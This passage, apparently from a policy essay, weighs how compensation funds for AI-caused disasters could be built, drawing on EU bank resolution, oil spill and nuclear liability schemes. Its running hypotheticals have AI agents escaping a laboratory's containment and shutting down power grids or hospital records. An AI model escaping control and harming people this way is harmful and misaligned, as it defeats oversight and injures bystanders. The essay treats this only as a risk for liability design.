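The first developer to take the precaution saves $329 million in contributions and $100 million in expected damages, so it gains by spending the $200 million. The saving in contributions depends on the precaution moving the developer's multiplier from the top of the range to the bottom. If containment were only one of many indicators, the saving would be smaller. The precaution would have to move the multiplier by about a third of the range to cover its cost.

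As the last row shows, a fund that copied the bank formula exactly would still collect $4 billion after all five developers had halved their risk, so each would pay twice the fair price. Some would then shut down systems that were worth running. An AI fund should collect less in total when the industry becomes safer.

The bank fund also stops collecting regular contributions once it reaches its target. It reached that target at the end of 2023, with about €78 billion, and the Single Resolution Board, which runs it, asked for no regular contributions in 2024. When contributions stop, risky banks pay no more than safe ones. Banks have other supervisors to keep them careful, but AI developers have fewer, so their fund should keep charging for risk after it reaches its target. It could use the surplus for safety research or refund it equally to all members, which would leave their incentives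 intact.

Size is a poor starting point too. A start-up one-twentieth the size of a large developer would pay about a twentieth as much, even if its system were just as dangerous. Its fair contribution would be higher than the large developer's, because it has less money of its own to pay victims before the fund has to. The formula should start with the harm a system could do, and the multiplier should have a much wider range than 0.8 to 1.5.

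Someone would have to inspect the developers to set these multipliers. The Commission's AI Office can already evaluate general-purpose models and request documents from their developers, which gives Europe a better start than the United States has.

### The public layer

The fund would take 20 years to collect $80 billion at $4 billion a year. If one developer caused the accident after five years, the fund would hold $20 billion. Under the bank fund's rules, it could demand extra contributions of up to three times the normal yearly amount. If the responsible developer were bankrupt, the other four would pay an extra $9.6 billion, and the fund would have to borrow about $50 billion.

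Member states could guarantee that loan and let the fund repay it from later contributions. Because developers would ultimately pay, this would fit Parliament's view that public money shouldn't fill insurance gaps. But four developers paying $800 million each would need about 16 years to repay the loan, even without interest. If they went bankrupt or left Europe, taxpayers would have to repay the rest, so states should charge a risk-based fee for the guarantee.

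States should also agree on the guarantee before an accident. Euro-area governments planned to let their rescue fund, the European Stability Mechanism, lend the bank fund up to €68 billion, but every member first had to ratify a treaty change. Italy's parliament voted against ratification in December 2023. A guarantee for AI victims could face the same difficulty, especially in countries that have no large AI developers and expect few benefits from the industry.

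The bank fund's order of payment is worth copying. The fund generally can't absorb a bank's losses until the bank's shareholders and creditors have borne losses equal to at least 8% of its liabilities. An AI fund should be stricter and normally pay only after the responsible developer has run out of money, as in Friedman's plan.

### Paying claims across borders

A power cut could affect homes and factories in a dozen countries, and their courts might disagree about what caused it. A European claims body could investigate the cause once, with a right of appeal, and let national offices handle individual claims. Motor insurance already divides the work in a similar way. Someone injured by a driver from another member state can claim through a representative or compensation body in their own country.

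The investigators would need the developer's records. The expert group recommended that producers build logging into their technology where practical, and that when a producer fails to do so, courts presume that the missing logs would have supported the victim's claim. Under this rule, a developer that had deleted its agents' logs couldn't use the lack of evidence to defeat a claim. The claims body would also need the power to pay victims quickly and then recover the money from the developer.

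### Harm outside Europe

The calculations above assume that the fund pays victims everywhere, but European governments would be reluctant to guarantee compensation for a power cut in Texas. Suppose a fifth of the $100 billion harm falls in Europe and the developer's own $20 billion is divided evenly among all victims. European victims would then be $16 billion short.

A fund covering only that shortfall would charge the developer a fair price of $160 million a year without the $200 million precaution and $80 million with it. The precaution would therefore save the developer $80 million in charges and $100 million in expected damages. That total is $20 million less than the precaution costs, so the developer would still skip it.

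The EU could avoid this problem by requiring the precaution from any developer that sells frontier models in Europe. People elsewhere would benefit too, since better containment of a developer's tests reduces the risk for everyone. But a developer that sells nothing in Europe could ignore both the rule and the fund, and its agents could still shut down a European power grid.

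## A worldwide fund

A European fund could not charge developers that sell nothing in Europe. A worldwide fund, set up by treaty, would aim to charge those developers too. Shipping and nuclear power already have international schemes of this kind.

### Where a national fund stops

If AI agents escaped from a laboratory in California and wrecked the patient records of hospitals in São Paulo, an American fund that paid only American victims would not compensate the hospitals, and its fees would not reflect the harm to them. To win compensation in court, the hospitals would need a judge willing to hear the case, a law that made the developer liable, and a judgment they could enforce where the developer keeps its money. *Fundamentals of Nuclear Liability and International Framework* (2026), from the nuclear transport association WNTI, describes similar difficulties when radiation crosses a border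 between countries with no treaty. Victims of the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, sued the American company Union Carbide in New York, but the judge sent the case to India, where the government settled for $470 million.

Smaller claims raise the same problem. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. He never sued, but the case raised the questions of which country's courts would hear it and which country's law would apply. Tran also imagines a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, patients may have a claim against the local company, but it is legally unsettled whether they have one against the American developer.

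Developers can also move to a state without a fund. With a fully risk-priced fund, the developer in the running example takes the $200 million precaution and pays a total of $700 million a year. With strict liability and no fund, it would skip the precaution and expect to pay $200 million, so moving would save it $500 million a year. Customers, data centres and engineers are hard to relocate, but a company could more easily move just its riskiest tests.

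### How the oil funds work

A tanker's owner is strictly liable for oil spills and must carry insurance, but can normally limit its liability to an amount linked to the ship's tonnage (IOPC Funds (2025)). Two international funds then provide additional compensation.

| Layer | Who pays | Total available to victims |
|---|---|---|
| Shipowner | The owner's insurer | About $6 million for a small tanker, up to about $125 million for the largest |
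| 1992 Fund | Companies that receive oil in member states | Just under $300 million |
| Supplementary Fund | Companies that receive oil in the states that joined this layer | About $1 billion |

Any company that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year must contribute, according to IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026). Companies in India received 17% of the 1.42 billion tonnes that counted towards contributions in 2024, and those in Japan and South Korea about 10% each. The 1992 Fund asked for £34.5 million for 2026, or roughly 2 pence a tonne. Thirty-eight member states received no such oil in 2024, so membership costs them very little.

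That helps explain why so many states have joined. The 1992 Fund will have 123 members and the Supplementary Fund 34 once Solomon Islands joins both on 27 November 2026. The United States is only an observer and relies on a national fund that Congress activated after the Exxon Valdez spill of 1989. China takes part only for Hong Kong. Brazil, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia are not members either.

The funds have paid £823 million for more than 150 incidents since 1978. They handle large numbers of small claims well. After the tanker Princess Empress sank off the Philippines in 2023, a local office registered 40,842 claims, mostly from the fishing industry, and had made payments on 36,873 of them by the end of 2025. When a spill in Singapore reached Malaysia in 2024, 137 Malaysian fishers claimed from the same fund as the Singaporean victims, and the fund hired Malaysian experts to assess the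 fishers' losses.

They have worked much less well for very large spills. When the tanker Prestige broke up off Spain in 2002, the shipowner's layer and the 1992 Fund together could pay only about €172 million. Spanish courts later put the damage at more than €1.4 billion, and the case was still open at the end of 2025. Governments created the Supplementary Fund in 2003, partly in response, but it has never had to pay for a spill. Its limit of about $1 billion would cover 1% of the damage from the accident in the running example.

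Like the vaccine tax, the levy gives nobody much reason to prevent harm. An oil company pays the same per tonne whether its oil arrives in a new tanker or a rusting one, and the shipowner's liability is capped. Shipping relies mostly on port inspections and construction rules, such as the requirement for double hulls, to prevent spills.

Even a cheap levy is hard to enforce across 122 countries. The IOPC Funds report that contributors pay 98% of what they owe, but 30 member states had not filed all their oil reports by the end of 2025. The Dominican Republic was 26 years behind. The 1992 Fund can defer payments to the government of a state that is two years behind, though it still pays private victims there. Since 2023, it can also bill companies from estimates. An AI fund would find it harder to make such estimates because training runs are harder for outsiders to count than tankers.

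### How the nuclear conventions work

The nuclear conventions make a plant's operator strictly and exclusively liable for accidents, and require the operator to have insurance or other financial security. They usually send all claims to the courts of the state where the accident happened, and other members must recognise those courts' judgments. Most of the conventions date from the 1960s, but the Soviet Union had joined none of them when a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 and spread fallout over much of Europe. In the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Probably Not Required to Pay Damages, Law Experts Say*, law experts said that other countries had little prospect of recovering their losses. Britain restricted sheep sales from some farms until 2012, and British taxpayers compensated the farmers.

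Chernobyl led governments to link the two older conventions and, in 1997, to adopt the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, which is open to every state. Under the treaty's text, which Britain published as the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (2025), the state where the accident happened must first ensure that 300 million Special Drawing Rights are available. A Special Drawing Right, or SDR, is an International Monetary Fund unit worth about $1.40, so this is a little over $400 million. If the money runs out, every member state contributes public funds. In simplified form, state i pays, in SDRs,

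300 × Cᵢ + (uᵢ / Σⱼ uⱼ) × 10% × Σⱼ (300 × Cⱼ)

where C is the heat output of a state's reactors in megawatts and u is its share of the United Nations budget. The first part charges states for the risk they create and the second for their ability to pay. Half of the shared money is for victims outside the accident state, unless that state has set aside at least 600 million SDRs of its own for victims everywhere.

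Each country's contribution is small. A large, 3,000-megawatt reactor adds about $1.3 million to its country's share, while American operators owe one another about $158 million per reactor under the Price-Anderson Act. According to the *Explanatory Memorandum on the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (2025) from Britain's Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, the shared fund would provide about £120 million per accident, of which Britain would pay £6.6 million. Japan's cost estimate for Fukushima was more than 1,000 times the whole fund. Governments evidently accept much less responsibility for accidents abroad than an industry accepts for accidents within one country.

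The convention has 12 members: Argentina, Benin, Britain, Canada, Ghana, India, Japan, Montenegro, Morocco, Romania, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. They had about 180 power reactors in 2023, more than the members of any other nuclear liability convention (IAEA, 2023). France and Germany belong to a European arrangement that provides more money, up to €1.5 billion per accident, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *New treaties to strengthen rights of people affected by nuclear accidents* (2021). China, South Korea and South Africa have similar national laws but have joined none of the conventions, according to WNTI.

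Japan was also outside the convention when the Fukushima plant melted down in 2011, and joined in 2015. American sailors who had helped with the relief effort sued the plant's operator in California, and the case lasted more than seven years before American courts dismissed it in favour of Japan's. If both countries had been bound by the convention, it would have settled from the start which court should hear the case.

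### Tran's outline for AI

Tran examines these nuclear conventions, vaccine compensation and the International Monetary Fund's rescues as possible models for AI. The paper sketches a global system with four elements:

- strict liability;
- channelling, which means directing all claims to one responsible party;
- pooled funds for harm that is delayed, spread out or hard to trace;
- layers, with private insurers paying first, national funds next and states together last.

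Tran thinks the political obstacles are too great and so "does not propose a specific institutional design". The paper doesn't specify what event would trigger a payment, how much each contributor would owe or who would run the system.

It suggests that different harms need different payers. Private insurers can handle simple losses with obvious victims, such as a company misled by a chatbot. Sudden, complicated crises, such as an AI attack on infrastructure in several countries, would need governments to act together. There is no good model for covering slow damage, such as AI gradually making public information less reliable, since governments have struggled to share even the costs of climate change. A worldwide fund should exclude slow damage, because nobody could say when the harm had happened or who was owed money.

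For individual injuries, Tran points to the no-fault scheme that international organisations set up for COVID-19 vaccines in poorer countries. It could compensate people even in war zones and states without working courts. An AI fund with its own claims office could do the same for the São Paulo hospitals or for hospitals in a much poorer country.

Tran acknowledges several difficulties. Governments would argue over what counts as an "AI incident". A high insurance minimum, like the €700 million that European nuclear operators must provide, could exclude countries with little capital or few insurers. Channelling liability to the operator works for a nuclear plant because the operator is large and easy to identify, but the last company in an AI supply chain may be a start-up. Trout and the Future of Life Institute would avoid that problem by making frontier developers liable instead.

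Tran also doubts that the public should pay, because vaccines protect whole populations, while most AI development is private and commercial. Risk-based fees would answer much of this objection, but a treaty would have to stop governments from quietly paying the fees for their own developers.

According to the paper, the largest obstacle to a worldwide fund is rivalry between the United States and China. Each country might hesitate to accept costs or inspections that the other avoided. Most frontier AI developers are based in these two countries, and neither country has fully joined the international oil spill compensation funds.

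### Why states would rather let others pay

Suppose the harm from the $100 billion accident would fall equally on ten states, one of which is home to the developer. The $200 million precaution prevents $500 million of expected harm a year, but only $50 million of that would fall on the home state. A government that counted only its own citizens' costs would not require the precaution because, like a judgment-proof developer, it would bear only part of the harm.

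Now suppose five of the ten states have one such developer each. If all five require the precaution, each pays $200 million and avoids $250 million of expected harm. But each would do better by free riding, or letting the other four act, since it would then avoid $200 million of expected harm and pay nothing. The five states without developers can also free ride, because each gains $250 million whatever it contributes.

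A rule that made developers pay foreign victims in full would change how the home state weighs harm done abroad, because its own companies would pay for that harm. The same expense would give the home state a reason to refuse to sign.

Compensation is easier to organise than safety because a fund can refuse to pay victims in states that don't join. This gives states that expect to be victims a reason to join. According to Bellona (2005), an environmental group, Russia ratified a nuclear liability convention partly because it would otherwise have received nothing after an accident in a neighbouring country. A state with many frontier developers and rich domestic insurers would gain less from the cover and pay more for it. An AI fund might therefore attract a hundred states that are likely victims but fail to attract the two countries that matter most.

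Even small contributions can deter states from joining a fund. The Embassy of Ghana in Austria's *Ghana Signs Amendment to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* attributes low African membership to fears about what states without reactors would owe. In January 2026, the convention's members agreed to exempt all such states. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Explanatory Memorandum on an Amendment to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation* (2026) estimates that this will shrink the fund by about £4,000 per accident. All 12 members must still ratify the change. An AI treaty could gain members and lose little money by exempting states without frontier developers from the start.

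### Making membership a condition of market access

Members could refuse to let a developer sell its models unless it contributed to the fund. Similarly, the oil treaties require a member state to check that any large tanker entering its ports has insurance, even if the ship is registered in a state that never joined. The levy is also charged where the oil arrives, so shipowners can't avoid it by registering elsewhere.

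In the running example, contributing and taking the precaution cost a developer $500 million a year more than staying out. A developer that earns $2 billion a year worldwide before these costs will contribute if more than a quarter of those earnings come from member states. A group that included the EU might reach that share for some developers, but a group of small states would not and would lose access to the models.

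This approach has several problems. A developer could sell through one company and run dangerous experiments in another, so the condition would have to cover the whole corporate group. A developer that published a model's weights would make no sale to block. The United States might also treat the fee as a tariff on its companies and retaliate. Some businesses will operate outside the rules altogether, as they do in shipping. The IOPC Funds warn about the "dark fleet" of unsafe and often uninsured tankers, which has grown as owners try to evade sanctions.

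Trade can also encourage states to join a treaty without threats. An American consortium will build Poland's first nuclear power plant, and the European Parliament's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage and its amendment* (2026) gives a common legal framework with the United States as one reason for Poland to join the nuclear convention. The British government likewise expected membership to protect its nuclear suppliers from claims. The convention attracts suppliers because it makes only the operator liable. An AI treaty could offer developers one set of claims in one court, and they might pay a fee for this. A low cap on damages would also win their support, but it would weaken their reason to be careful.

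### Starting with a few states

A small group of states can gain from cooperating before the rest of the world joins. In the ten-state example, one state with a developer and four without would together avoid $250 million of expected harm a year if that developer took the $200 million precaution. If each of the five paid $40 million, each would come out $10 million ahead. Possible victims would be paying for a foreign company's safety, which seems unfair, but they would be better off than if nobody acted. A sixth state would still benefit without paying.

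An international fund that starts small can stay small for a long time. The nuclear supplementary convention took from 1997 to 2015 to enter into force. Governments first adopted a treaty for chemical spills at sea in 1996, and the director of the oil funds expects it to take effect in 2027. A few willing governments could act sooner by writing the same liability rule and insurance requirement into their own laws and pooling the contributions later.

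### Fixing the court and the contributions in advance

A treaty could settle the legal questions that foreign victims face. Nuclear claims go to the courts of the country where the accident happened. That rule doesn't transfer easily to AI, because agents may run on servers in three countries and do damage in a dozen others. When the location of a nuclear accident is uncertain, the conventions send claims to the courts of the operator's home country. For AI, those courts would often belong to a government keen to protect its leading company. The arrangement suggested for Europe, with one investigation and local claims, would be fairer if every member had to enforce the awards.

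Fixed contributions would prevent governments from haggling after an accident. The nuclear formula is easy to verify because anyone can check a reactor's output. The obvious equivalent for AI is computing power, but, as in Trout's and Friedman's plans, contributions based on it would not reflect how careful a developer was. A fairer formula would need international inspectors inside the laboratories. Governments that regard frontier AI as a military asset would probably refuse to admit them, but might accept inspections by their own officials to a common standard.

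### A developer from a state that stayed out

Suppose a developer in a non-member state loses control of its agents, and the agents shut down hospitals in a member state. The oil and nuclear treaties would treat the victims in opposite ways.

In February 2024, a barge called the Gulfstream capsized off Tobago and spilled thousands of tonnes of oil. It had no insurer, investigators have not established who owned it, and the tug linked to it escaped from arrest in Angola. The 1992 Fund accepted claims anyway, because the damage was in a member state, and had paid about $6.5 million by the end of 2025. The nuclear supplementary fund covers only accidents at installations in member states, so it would pay nothing if an accident elsewhere caused damage in a member state.

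The oil rule is clearly better for the hospitals, but it makes members pay for a risk they don't control. If a fifth of the $100 billion harm fell in member states, their expected loss would be $200 million a year, and the outside developer would contribute nothing. The fund could take over the victims' claims and seize whatever the developer owned in member states, such as data centres or money that customers owed it. It might recover a lot from a large company and nothing from one like the owner of the Gulfstream.

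Members could also charge the businesses that used the outsider's model, as the oil funds charge companies that receive oil, but at a rate that depended on the model's risk. If the developer took the $200 million precaution, its customers' levy would fall from $200 million to $100 million, and it could raise its prices by up to the $100 million they saved. That would cover at most half the cost of the precaution. If the developer expected never to pay damages itself, the levy would make the precaution worthwhile only if at least two fifths of the harm fell in member states. If the developer had no customers in member states, the members would have to pay the hospitals out of their own contributions.
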